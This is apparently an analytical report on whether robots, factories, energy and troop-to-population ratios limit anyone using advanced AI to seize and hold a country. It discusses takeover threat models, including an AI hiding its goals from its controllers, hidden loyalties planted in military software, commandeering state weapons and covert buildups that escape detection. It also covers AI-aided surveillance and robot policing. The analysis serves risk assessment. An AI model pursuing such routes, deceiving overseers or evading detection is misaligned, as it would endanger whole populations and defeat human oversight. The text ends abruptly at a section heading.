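# Physical and industrial limits on turning AI capability into coercive force

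## The skeptical claim and its six premises

Coercive force is the ability to make people comply by physically harming them or credibly threatening to. States hold most of it, through armies, police forces and prisons, and rulers have always needed many people to use it for them. Several researchers now argue that AI could end that dependence, so a group with far better AI than anyone else might take over a country or even the world. Skeptics answer that AI is software, and that power over people also requires robots, drones, factories, energy and supply lines. Those take years to build and are hard to hide.

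The worry comes in more than one version. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He argues that a large population of AIs without bodies should worry people too, even if the AIs are no cleverer than humans, as long as they are numerous and can quickly gather resources of their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, argues that a very small group, or one person, could use AI to overthrow a government, even in an established democracy.

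Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give the most general form of the skeptical answer. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that talk of "superintelligence" obscures the difference between capability and power. A system may solve problems very well and still have little means of changing anything around it.

### Coercive force and control

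In this report, control means lasting compliance across a territory and its population. The ability to destroy things there is not enough to achieve it. Suppose an air force destroys a city's power station, bridges and town hall, and nobody can shoot down its planes. It has a great deal of coercive force, but the people in the ruins may still hide fugitives, refuse to pay taxes and shoot the governor the attackers send in. Pilots cannot check identity papers from the air or find out who has buried a rifle in the garden. Somebody has to be on the ground to do that, and has to stay there.

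Given this distinction, skeptics can doubt that AI will give anybody control and still find plenty to be alarmed about. A group with very good AI might kill a great many people with an engineered virus and rule nobody afterwards. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist and the most persistent of the skeptics, notes in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, that Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on such dangers, including cyberattacks and synthetic viruses.

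### Three kinds of power seeker

A power seeker is whoever is trying to seize control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with humanity's from takeover by the humans who control the best AI. For human power seekers, it matters a good deal whether they already hold public office.

A private group, such as the leadership of a leading AI company, starts with software and money, possibly a great deal of money. It has no soldiers or police powers, and it would be committing a crime if it detained people.

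Unlike the company, state officials such as presidents and generals already command part of an army or police force and can sign contracts for more weapons. But they rely on people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought considers people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders one of the crucial checks on power throughout history, and notes that even dictators today need others to stay in power.

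An AI system acting for itself can at first use only the computers it can reach over a network, whatever those computers operate, and the people it can persuade, pay, deceive or blackmail. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, calls this a "massive material disadvantage" relative to governments and large corporations, which already own resources and will not want to give them up. The system also runs on hardware that belongs to somebody else.

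In practice these categories may overlap. An executive who plants a hidden loyalty in software that an army later buys has a source of power beyond private wealth. Davidson and colleagues also consider a coup in which the plotter succeeds for a while, but then loses power to their own AI, which had concealed its goals.

### The six premises

Skeptics seldom write their argument out in steps. Written out, it has six premises.

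1. **Control needs armed presence in large numbers.** Somebody, or something, must be on the spot to guard, search and arrest, across the whole territory and for as long as the control is to last.
2. **Without willing humans, that presence must consist of machines.** A power seeker whom few people will serve has to replace soldiers and police with robots and drones.
3. **The machines take years to build.** Anyone can copy a program in moments. Robots are physical objects, as Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, remind their readers, and factories have to make them one at a time.
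4. **The machines, and the AI behind them, need constant supply and power.** Robots need charging and spare parts. Data centers need electricity, and people to keep them running.
5. **Others would see a buildup and stop it.** Governments, neighbors and employees would notice an army under construction while it was still weak enough to shut down.
6. **The power seeker cannot take a ready-made force instead.** Commandeering, which means gaining command of weapons, surveillance and command systems that a state already owns, will not work.

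The conclusion is that no power seeker, however good its AI, could seize control, at least not quickly or by surprise. The argument works by elimination. Armed presence consists of people or machines, so if people will not serve, the power seeker must take or build machines. Premise 6 rules out taking them, and premises 3, 4 and 5 rule out building them.

Without premise 1, a few machines or a single frightening threat might be enough. Premise 2 is close to a truism, but it depends on the condition "without willing humans". Skeptics tend to assume that the power seeker meets this condition, though a president with a devoted following does not.

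The skeptical claim needs both premise 3 and premise 5. If factories could produce an army in two weeks, nobody would have time to respond, even if everyone could see it happening. If nobody could see the factories, the power seeker could spend years building the army.

The argument needs premise 4, on what the finished force would consume, even if other people would stop the buildup. First, outsiders can stop a builder who depends on parts and electricity that they can withhold, but a builder who needed nothing from them could continue behind its own defenses even after they noticed. Second, control has to last, and a force that runs out of spare parts in its second month will not maintain it.

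Without premise 6, the middle of the argument no longer holds, because the state has already built the weapons and pays for the fuel, and an army's tanks don't arouse suspicion.

An argument that needs all six of its premises is fragile. If each premise were 90 percent likely to be true and the six were independent, the chance that all held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 74 percent. These figures are only illustrative because the premises are not independent. For example, whatever made robots quick to build would probably also make them easier to repair. If one premise failed, a power seeker would have a route to taking over a country but would still have to complete it.

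### Which premise each reply denies

The best-known replies dispute different premises. Some people point to cheap drones to deny premise 3, that the machines take years to build. The war in Ukraine has shown that small firms can make deadly weapons quickly and in large numbers, so a power seeker need not wait for robots that walk and open doors. People who add that a few drone operators can do the work of many soldiers also deny premise 1.

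Others accept that the first robots will come slowly but argue that later ones will come faster. Once machines can build more machines without human labor, output could grow faster as the number of machines increases, a process some writers call an industrial explosion. This is another objection to premise 3. If this process went far enough, it would also undermine premise 4, because an AI with its own mines, factories and power plants would no longer need anyone to supply it.

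Rule by threat challenges premise 1. People may obey someone who can destroy their city even when there is no soldier in sight, and if they do, the large numbers are unnecessary. Commandeering challenges premise 6, and it suits officials best because they already command part of the force.

A less common reply, from Davidson and colleagues, is that AI could make a buildup secret as well as fast, contrary to premise 5. Another, from Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, bears on premise 2. In a published debate, she and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee accepts that this could happen well before robots can do everything, but he thinks, or at least hopes, that people would not put up with it.

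The same debate bears on premise 4. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee argue about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough machines, mines, factories and power plants to maintain and expand itself without people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI running, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to count them, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

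She also thinks an AI that means to wipe humanity out must be self-sufficient. An AI that wants to rule people can get supplies more easily, because its subjects can keep running the power plants, but obedience is a bigger problem for it because it needs them to come to work.

### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

Lee's shortest statement of the claim is that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth". In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he considered how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers might build and hide an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, he argued, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits will work out what they are making, and some will tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the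 AI would need to build ports and airports before factories, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world might accumulate a lot of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

This argument is persuasive about a builder who needs human workers and has no lawful reason to own a giant factory, but less so about a company that already makes robots in bulk, which would have its permits and suppliers in place. Davidson and colleagues imagine a scenario in which the government tries to break up such a company as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders its robot workforce to manufacture an army of tiny drones.

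Lee also argues from history. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power. Building a bomb and intercepting German messages took vast resources, which governments controlled, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman remained in charge of people cleverer than themselves. This is good evidence that a clever outsider is unlikely to take power. It is no reassurance about insiders, because Truman ended up with the bomb, and a head of state with sole access to a new weapon is one of the people Davidson and colleagues worry about.

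Lee also expects rival labs to match any leading system within a few months, so that humans facing a rogue AI would have the second-best system to advise them. Forethought expects the opposite. Rising costs could leave only a few leading projects, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. If that is right, the people who are supposed to notice a buildup under premise 5 may be badly outmatched by the people they are watching.

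Similar doubts appear in online forums where people who do fear an AI takeover debate one another. Some writers there stress that new weapons require testing, precision machinery and know-how that reasoning alone can't provide. Others stress logistics, arguing that an AI that wrecked the economy while seizing power would also wreck the industry it needs to keep running. Some of these writers conclude that a takeover would be slow rather than impossible, and that the delay would give humans time to detect it.

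Davidson and colleagues agree with the skeptics about the present but disagree about how long it will last. Building a significant military force today is "inherently slow and visible", they write, and the authorities would shut down a private army long before it could challenge a national one. Their report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and can also run robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. With such AI, they expect one project to contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and they expect factories without human workers to be much easier to keep secret. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about robots, which Davidson and colleagues assume will be available and Lee expects to develop slowly.

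Davidson and colleagues disagree with Lee about premise 6 less than one might expect. Three of the four ways in which they think military AI could produce a coup use machines the state has already deployed, so they require no construction. Lee calls automated weapons that go rogue or fall to hackers "one of the most plausible existential risks from AI", and wants militaries to keep human operators in control of their drones. He sees premise 6 as depending partly on governments keeping to that policy, and his argument loses the premise if they abandon it.

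Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a power grab by a small group was not science fiction, given how common military coups have been when people could get away with them. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile that treats the danger as serious, lists counterarguments, including the possibility that power will stay distributed by default.

That leaves premise 1, and the question of how large the large numbers have to be. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions" where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. A few battalions can take a capital, but whether they can hold a country depends on how many of its soldiers, police officers and clerks keep working and obey the new ruler.

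## How many troops or police it takes to control a population

A small force can topple a government. In late 2001, about 300 American special forces soldiers, supported by air strikes and Northern Alliance fighters, brought down the Taliban in Afghanistan. Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) puts the force still securing the country in 2003 at 15,000. The true ratio is less than fifty to one, because thousands of Afghans fought beside the 300, but toppling a government and holding a country clearly take forces of different sizes. Premise 1 is about the force needed to hold a country.

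### Winning, policing, occupying and suppressing

The number of soldiers needed to defeat an army depends mostly on that army, but once it has surrendered, the size of the population matters more, because troops have to patrol streets and guard buildings wherever people live. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the American military, made this argument in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He compared past operations by their force ratio, the number of armed personnel per 1,000 inhabitants.

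A quiet population takes the fewest troops or police to control. The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people in 1993, or 3.1 counting civilian police employees. *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath, 2006), a historical study for the U.S. Army, found an average of 4.1 per 1,000 people in a sample of big American cities a decade later.

Occupying a defeated country that does not fight back takes relatively few troops. When the Americans in Germany switched to a police-style occupation in late 1945, they planned one constable for every 450 Germans (2.2 per 1,000), which Quinlivan judges entirely adequate for keeping order and chasing black marketeers. McGrath's figure for the same phase is 6.2 per 1,000, so the ratio depends heavily on who is counted. In Japan the occupiers had 4.9 per 1,000. Because planners feared resistance that never came, they had asked for 8.3 per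 1,000 in Japan and 56 in Austria, where 11 turned out to be enough.

Suppressing an uprising takes far more troops and police. In Malaya in 1952 the British had about 111,000 full-time soldiers and police for 5.5 million people, and in Northern Ireland they had about 32,000 for 1.6 million. Both ratios are roughly 20 per 1,000 people, and the British maintained that level in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years.

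Forces with the same ratio can have very different degrees of control. The United Nations force in Cambodia in the early 1990s had 2.2 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, the same as the constables in Germany, but it had no presence outside the large towns and, in Quinlivan's view, no plausible means of coercing anyone.

### How 20 per 1,000 became a rule

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and pointed out that not all of the operations had succeeded, but many readers took a rule from them anyway. In The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, the military historian Shawn Woodford says Quinlivan looked at 13 cases and concluded that success required 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The text of the 1995 article discusses only six operations, two of which reached that ratio.

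In 2003 Quinlivan estimated that Iraq, which had 25 million people, would require 500,000 foreign troops, or 20 for every 1,000 people. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that stabilizing the country would take several hundred thousand. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called this "wildly off the mark". The United States went in with far fewer, and the insurgency that followed made Quinlivan's and Shinseki's estimates look right.

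The number then entered military doctrine in 2006, when the Army and Marine Corps issued the manual *Counterinsurgency*. It reported that most recommendations fell between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents (soldiers and police on the government's side, including local ones) per 1,000 residents, and that many people considered 20 the minimum. Politicians and journalists later used the number less carefully than the manual did. When researchers asked the people who wrote it what they had meant, they replied that they had needed some benchmark but that the evidence was too uncertain for a firmer endorsement.

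The rule did not last long. A 2009 manual for all the armed services kept the idea of measuring troops against population but dropped the number. The 2013 revision of that manual contained neither, nor did the U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), which replaced the 2006 manual. Woodford thinks the likely reason was better statistical work. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests another reason, that a war-weary country wanted a way to fight insurgencies without massive troop commitments.

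### What the statistical tests found

The best evidence for numbers comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the Pentagon. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, took 41 uprisings since the Second World War from an Army database. For each they estimated the peak number of counterinsurgents per 1,000 people in the area where the fighting took place. They then fitted a logistic regression, a method that turns a measured quantity into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If *d* is the force ratio, the probability *p* that the government's side succeeds is

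p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.766 − 0.047d))

The formula gives a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people, 54 percent at 20 and 75 percent at 40. Each additional 10 troops per 1,000 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6, with no threshold at 20. The formula also gives a 32 percent chance of success with no troops at all, so its estimates for very small forces should not be taken literally.

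Kneece and colleagues concluded that 20 was reasonable as a bare minimum but that high confidence might take 40 to 50. They report ten losses among the 16 conflicts below 20 per 1,000, and four among the 25 above it. (Other counts in the same paper imply seven failures above 20, so the tallies are best read loosely.)

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman assembled a much larger set of 171 campaigns since the First World War and published the results in 2011. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III*, Friedman too found that having more troops in the contested area was associated with better outcomes. But he found no statistical support for any benchmark, whether 20 per 1,000 or another figure, which suggests that a force of 19 per 1,000 would do about as well as one of 21.

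McGrath averaged the troop ratios of seven operations, from the Philippines in 1899 to Kosovo a century later. The mean was 10.76 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 13.26 with functioning local forces included. Only Kosovo reached 20 without local forces, and its population was so small that a modest force produced a high ratio.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies differ first over which population to count. If a country of five million has 20,000 soldiers, all in one rebellious province of a million people, the force ratio is 4 soldiers per 1,000 people for the whole country but 20 for the province. Most researchers counted the whole country and found no reliable link between troops and outcomes. Kneece and colleagues and Friedman counted only the area of conflict. This seems better, since armies don't spread soldiers evenly over a country when the fighting is in one part of it, but it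 requires researchers to decide afterwards where the boundaries of that area were.

Success is harder to define. Kneece and colleagues counted a government as successful if the insurgents did not defeat it militarily. By that definition, France succeeded in Algeria from 1954 to 1962, as did Portugal in Angola and Mozambique, although in all three wars the colonial power withdrew. When Kneece and colleagues tested for outright wins instead, the link with troop numbers was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they counted whole countries, or when they scored a few disputed wars the way other researchers had. Researchers often score the same war differently. Kneece and colleagues compared how five datasets had coded 36 wars, and all five agreed on only 11.

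This matters a great deal for premise 1, because France did not end up in control of Algeria. So a force of roughly 16 per 1,000, where the curve reaches 50 percent, gives an even chance of not being beaten. Ruling the territory afterwards probably takes more.

It is also unclear how much troop numbers contribute to success. Governments may send more soldiers to wars they expect to win, which would make soldiers look more useful than they are, or to the places with the worst uprisings, which would make them look less useful. In Iraq, the total including Iraqi forces reached about 20 per 1,000 during the American "surge" of 2007, and violence fell sharply. But at about the same time, Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda and the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had declared a ceasefire. Williams (2014), in *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, doubts that the surge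 would have worked without these developments. McGrath's averages can't settle the question because he looked only at operations generally regarded as successes, which leaves out any failures with the same ratio.

The Dupuy Institute instead measures the number of counterinsurgents per insurgent. Its researchers analysed 83 cases and found that this ratio was closely related to the outcome, and that governments with more than ten counterinsurgents per insurgent nearly always won. Kneece and colleagues rejected this measure because nobody knows how many insurgents there are. Woodford replies that the counts are probably wrong by half rather than by a factor of ten, and that random errors of that size barely change the result.

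The disagreement affects how much AI could reduce the force a ruler needs. If the required force depends on the size of the population, better intelligence cannot reduce it very much, but if it depends on the number of insurgents, a ruler who can identify rebels early and keep them few needs a much smaller force. Northern Ireland is a reason not to rely on the second view, since the Provisional IRA had perhaps a few hundred active members at a time and still tied down 32,000 soldiers and police.

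### A country of 50 million

In a country of 50 million people, each additional soldier or police officer per 1,000 residents means 50,000 more armed personnel. The police rates below are approximate recent figures from the FBI for the United States and Eurostat for the European Union.

| Basis | Per 1,000 | Armed personnel needed |
|---|---|---|
| American police, 2019 | 2.4 | 120,000 |
| European Union police, early 2020s | 3.4 | 170,000 |
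| McGrath's average, with local forces | 13.26 | 663,000 |
| Kneece and colleagues, 50 percent chance | 16 | 800,000 |
| The 2006 manual's minimum | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Kneece and colleagues, 75 percent chance | 40 | 2,000,000 |

The totals in the rows from 16 upwards apply only if the whole country is in revolt. If the uprising is confined to provinces with 10 million people, those provinces need 160,000 troops or police at 16 per 1,000. Ordinary policing of the other 40 million at the American rate takes another 96,000. The total is about 256,000, less than a third of the 800,000 needed at 16 per 1,000 nationwide.

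An occupier from outside also has to rotate its troops home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier has only a year between tours. At that rate, keeping a million soldiers deployed takes an army of three million. He concludes that many countries are too large for outsiders to stabilize. At 20 troops or police per 1,000 residents, controlling the entire world would take more than 160 million people.

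Premise 1 is therefore about right for a population that fights back but rather misleading for one that does not. Controlling a country that stays quiet takes roughly the police it already has, so a power seeker who inherits those police needs hardly anyone new. Whether it takes 120,000 people or a million depends on how the population reacts to the takeover, which the planners for Austria and Japan misjudged badly even with the full resources of the American military.

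### What lowers the number

Help from inside the country reduces the number of troops needed most. The Americans could hold Japan with 4.9 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants largely because the Japanese government and police kept working and carried out the occupiers' orders. Among McGrath's cases, the only thing the operations with few foreign troops had in common was a working local or substitute force.

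Williams reanalyzed the 41 wars studied by Kneece and colleagues, separating home governments from foreign and colonial ones. A home government had a 50 percent chance of success with about 12 troops or police per 1,000 people, while a foreign one needed about 25. For a 75 percent chance, the figures were about 23 and 68. The groups are small, so only the direction of the difference deserves much trust. Williams plausibly attributes it to foreigners not knowing the language, being unable to tell who belongs in a village, and provoking resistance because they are foreign. This suggests that a president who seized power at home would need a force closer to the lower figures. An AI system ruling in its own name could speak every language, but people might well see it as more foreign than any human ruler.

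Ruling by fear still takes many troops. In the early 1990s the Indian authorities used 115,000 soldiers and police in Punjab, 5.7 per 1,000 residents, in a campaign against Sikh militants that human rights groups accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Williams found that foreign powers relying on coercion needed 24 per 1,000 for an even chance of success, while those trying to win people over needed 17. Brutality pushes bystanders towards the rebels. The groups of cases are again small, though, and a government that resorts to terror may already have been losing.

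### Watching and arresting in East Germany

AI could make the largest difference in surveillance and the use of informers, which East Germany took further than any other state. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimate, some 189,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million. That is 5.5 staff and 11.5 informers per 1,000 people, or 17 in total, not counting ordinary police or the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in the country. The same ratios in a country of 50 million would mean about 277,000 staff and 576,000 informers.

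Much of this work was surveillance. Informers reported what colleagues and neighbors had said. Officers steamed open letters, listened to telephone calls and filed typed records of what they heard. Software can now transcribe calls, read messages and recognise faces across a whole population, whereas the Stasi had to choose whom to listen to. A ruler with good AI and access to the country's phones and cameras might manage with a small fraction of those 850,000 people. The system would still miss some conversations that an informer could have heard, such as those in a kitchen where nobody had brought a phone.

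The Stasi also made arrests. Its officers took people from their homes, interrogated them and guarded them in the ministry's own remand prisons. Better software does not do this physical work, and whether machines could do it depends on robots. But software can make each arrest more effective. Police who know which ten people are organising a march can detain those ten and may never have to face the marchers. This is the best reason to think that AI would lower the force ratio even if it did none of the physical work.

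Yet the Stasi's end shows that surveillance is not enough to control a population without force behind it. Leipzig's protest marches took place every Monday in the autumn of 1989, so the authorities hardly needed informers to learn of them. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched, and the several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen standing ready did not stop them. By mid-January 1990 demonstrators were inside the Stasi's headquarters in Berlin.

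Lack of numbers was only part of the reason the East German government did not crush the protest. Local leaders did not want a massacre, and Moscow had made clear that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks. Four months earlier, the Chinese government had sent a large army into Beijing, ordered it to shoot, and crushed a far bigger protest. Both governments knew who was protesting, but the Chinese government also had enough troops, and they obeyed its orders.

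### How many people a resistance needs

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied the question from the population's side, using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They thought the number of participants explained much of the difference, since far more people will join a march or a strike than will take up arms.

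Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5 percent of the population took an active part at its peak. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people, well above the million armed personnel in the table. The United States has close to 1.75 million prisoners and employs several hundred thousand officers to guard them, so a regime could not simply lock up a movement of that size.

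Like the figure of 20 per 1,000, the 3.5 percent figure is a pattern in past cases that later evidence has weakened. Chenoweth has since identified two movements that lost even though more than 3.5 percent of the population took part, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011. Both countries are small monarchies that could call on foreign troops. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never came near 3.5 percent. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth found that only about a third had succeeded since 2010, and that average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Governments have become better at repression, including digital surveillance, which is some evidence that surveillance can keep movements below the size at which they win.

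These figures may also apply less well to a power seeker with AI. Large movements often win because soldiers and police change sides or refuse to shoot, for example because their relatives may be in the crowd. A force of machines would not have that reason to refuse, so a movement of 3.5 percent of the population might achieve much less against it. People could still strike, but the effect would depend on whether the ruler still needed their work.

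## Whether robots can do the work of police, guards and occupying soldiers

Soldiers and police may be unwilling to act against a crowd that includes their relatives, and machines have no such ties. But to replace unwilling soldiers and police, as premise 2 requires, machines must also do the daily work of police officers, much of which is manual. As of late 2026, machines can watch a street and, with some help, patrol it, but they cannot reliably search a house or hold on to someone who fights back.

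### How ready robots are

The most useful general assessment comes from the research group Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They ignored machines that people steer remotely or that repeat a fixed program. For each task they judged whichever robot did best, whatever its shape. Their scale has five levels:

- **Early research stage:** robots have managed only fragments of the task.
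- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, at a proven profit to somebody, and meet the field's safety and quality standards.

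All three navigation tasks (carrying a person through a building, delivering food and maneuvering underwater) reached one of the top two levels. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling things, only picking and placing mixed items in a warehouse reached either level. Cooking a simple meal and assembling IKEA furniture ranked lowest. Moving around is easier because a robot can drift 10 centimeters off course while crossing a room without doing harm, but its hand cannot be that far off when reaching for a glass.

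Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to do in a new place, with new objects, what it learned somewhere else. Warehouse owners avoid this problem by arranging the building to suit the robot. An occupier cannot arrange a city this way, and residents who dislike the robots may rearrange it to stop them.

None of the 14 tasks is police work, but the five levels fit police work well enough for a rough rating.

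| Task | Approximate level | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Production deployment | Private rooms |
| Patrolling | Pilot deployment | Battery life, stairs, rough ground |
| Checking identity | Production deployment for faces on camera | People who will not stop |
| Searching a building | Significant limits in lab | Locks, drawers, clutter |
| Detaining someone who resists | Early research stage at best | Strength, balance and touch |
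| Guarding a site for weeks | Pilot deployment | Charging and breakdowns |
| Handling a crowd | Pilot deployment for directing people, lower for dispersing them | Crowds that refuse to move |

### Watching, patrolling and checking identity

The best-documented police robots are in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 of them went on duty on May 1, 2026. Each has a human-looking upper body on a four-wheeled base, though newspapers call them humanoids. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, the robots spot e-bike riders without helmets and vehicles over the stop line, politely ask them to follow the rules, and move their arms in time with the traffic lights. They carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot sends a file to a police center, and a human officer decides what to do.

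SUPCON, which makes the robots, says they have issued more than 170,000 warnings and cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify this, and The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* notes that nobody has published an independent audit of the robots' accuracy. SUPCON also says the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., but in late June People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) gave a total of 647.7 hours for the whole squad, or about 43 hours per robot in eight weeks, which is less than an hour a day. They have probably worked longer days since then, because they had issued only 25,000 warnings at the time.

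The ban on stopping people is partly a legal choice. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers rather than equipment, as The Next Web points out, and a ruler who had seized power could quickly change the law. But the robot would still be a wheeled camera with arms built for traffic signals, and a cyclist could ignore it and ride away.

Legged robots have walked beside police officers in Shenzhen. *Humanoid robot joins police patrols in China* (Ngo, 2025) describes the PM01, a 40-kilogram machine from the local company EngineAI, waving at pedestrians and responding to voice commands. On April 30, 2026, special police took out the company's larger T800, which weighs 75 kilograms and can run and do spinning kicks, according to Liu's *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets*. A less reliable source, RobotDyn's *Shenzhen’s Robotic Patrol*, reports that officials called one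 such outing a demonstration rather than a patrol program. That seems right, since none of these accounts describes a robot doing anything the officers beside it needed done. Elsewhere in the city, a more independent robot directs vehicles at a busy junction with no police on site, according to *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, 2026).

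Rivière and Denain estimate that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. Wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Weather may be less of a problem than it was. Zhang (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that police used a humanoid called the DR02 at the race on November 1. It patrolled preset routes, and its maker says it can withstand heavy rain and temperatures from −20 to 55°C.

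Checking identity is easy when people cooperate. Software can match a face on camera to a database, and humanoids already assist with security screening in the Shenzhen subway, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Commuters accept screening because they want to catch a train. Someone with a covered face and a borrowed phone can avoid being identified by walking on unless the robot can stop them, so checking the identity of unwilling people is about as hard as arresting them.

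### Searching and arresting

To search a house, a robot has to get in, look around and open things. Drones can look around. The Elios 3, a drone that Rivière and Denain describe, costs about $29,000, survives collisions and inspects boilers and caves without satellite navigation. Getting in without damage is harder, though an occupier who does not mind damage can break the door down. Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup, has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key at about a fifth of human speed, with no evidence that it could unlock a different door.

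Robots are poor at the physical parts of a search, such as opening wardrobes and lifting floorboards. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots failed about 88 percent of household tasks in Stanford University's latest AI Index. Singapore's police, prison and civil defense services want humanoids working beside their officers by 2028, according to *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026). One possible job is searching prison cells for contraband. The developers want better hands, more precise fingers and high-resolution touch sensors for this, as *Небезпечні завдання. Сингапур готує гуманоїдних роботів для роботи з вибухівкою* (InternetUA, 2026) explains. A prison cell is probably the easiest place to search, because it is tiny, the guards know what furniture is in it, and they can remove the occupant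 beforehand.

Arrest is harder still. A person under arrest may struggle, hit back and have friends nearby, and the police usually want that person alive. Reports from Hangzhou and Shenzhen include no case of a robot restraining anyone. Commercial engineers are working towards robots that cannot hurt people, because their customers want them. According to Understanding AI (2026), Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers, and plans to let them out once they can slow or stop whenever a person comes close. A ruthless ruler could ignore the risk of injury, but the robot would still have to stay upright while several people shoved it. Unitree, one of the two biggest makers of humanoids, says that a model it unveiled in October could shield someone from an attack and lift the front of a car, but lifting a car does not show that a robot could hold a struggling person.

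Robots can sometimes make people comply by threatening them, without physically handling them. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that its drones and ground robots had made Russian soldiers surrender with no infantry present. Those soldiers expected to die if they refused. An occupier who made the same threat to everyone who wouldn't open a door, and carried it out, would soon have too few people left to do the country's work.

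### Guarding sites and handling crowds

The robot that comes closest to guarding people by force works in a Singapore prison. It weighs 510 kilograms, is not humanoid, and patrols, detects fights and fires pepper spray. *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (Mujibah, 2026) reported that a three-month trial would begin in October. According to *Robot trials in prison* (Khattar, 2026), the robot is meant to respond before an officer does when a yard gets rowdy. A prison suits it much better than a city because the floors are flat, the doors lock and human officers are close by.

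Guarding a site for weeks mostly requires endurance. If a four-legged robot runs for two hours and takes two hours to charge, each post needs two robots, plus spares. Humanoids have less endurance. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July that operators of Unitree's G1, one of the most common models, get five to 15 minutes of work out of it before it needs 10 minutes to cool. Fixed cameras and wheeled machines avoid most of these limits, and fences need no power. Robot guards that run the same software could also all stop at once. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to The Next Web.

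Crowds have so far been more curious than frightened. When the Hangzhou robots went on duty, people made congestion worse by gathering in the streets and crosswalks to film them, according to The Independent's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad* (2026). Chinese firms exhibited humanoids for riot control at a Beijing trade fair in August, according to an AI-generated incident summary, OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026). An exhibition doesn't show whether a robot can withstand a few hundred people pushing it. A legged robot has to balance actively and falls over if its motors stop, so a half-tonne machine on a stable base would be better for riot control.

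### The Phantom trial in Ukraine

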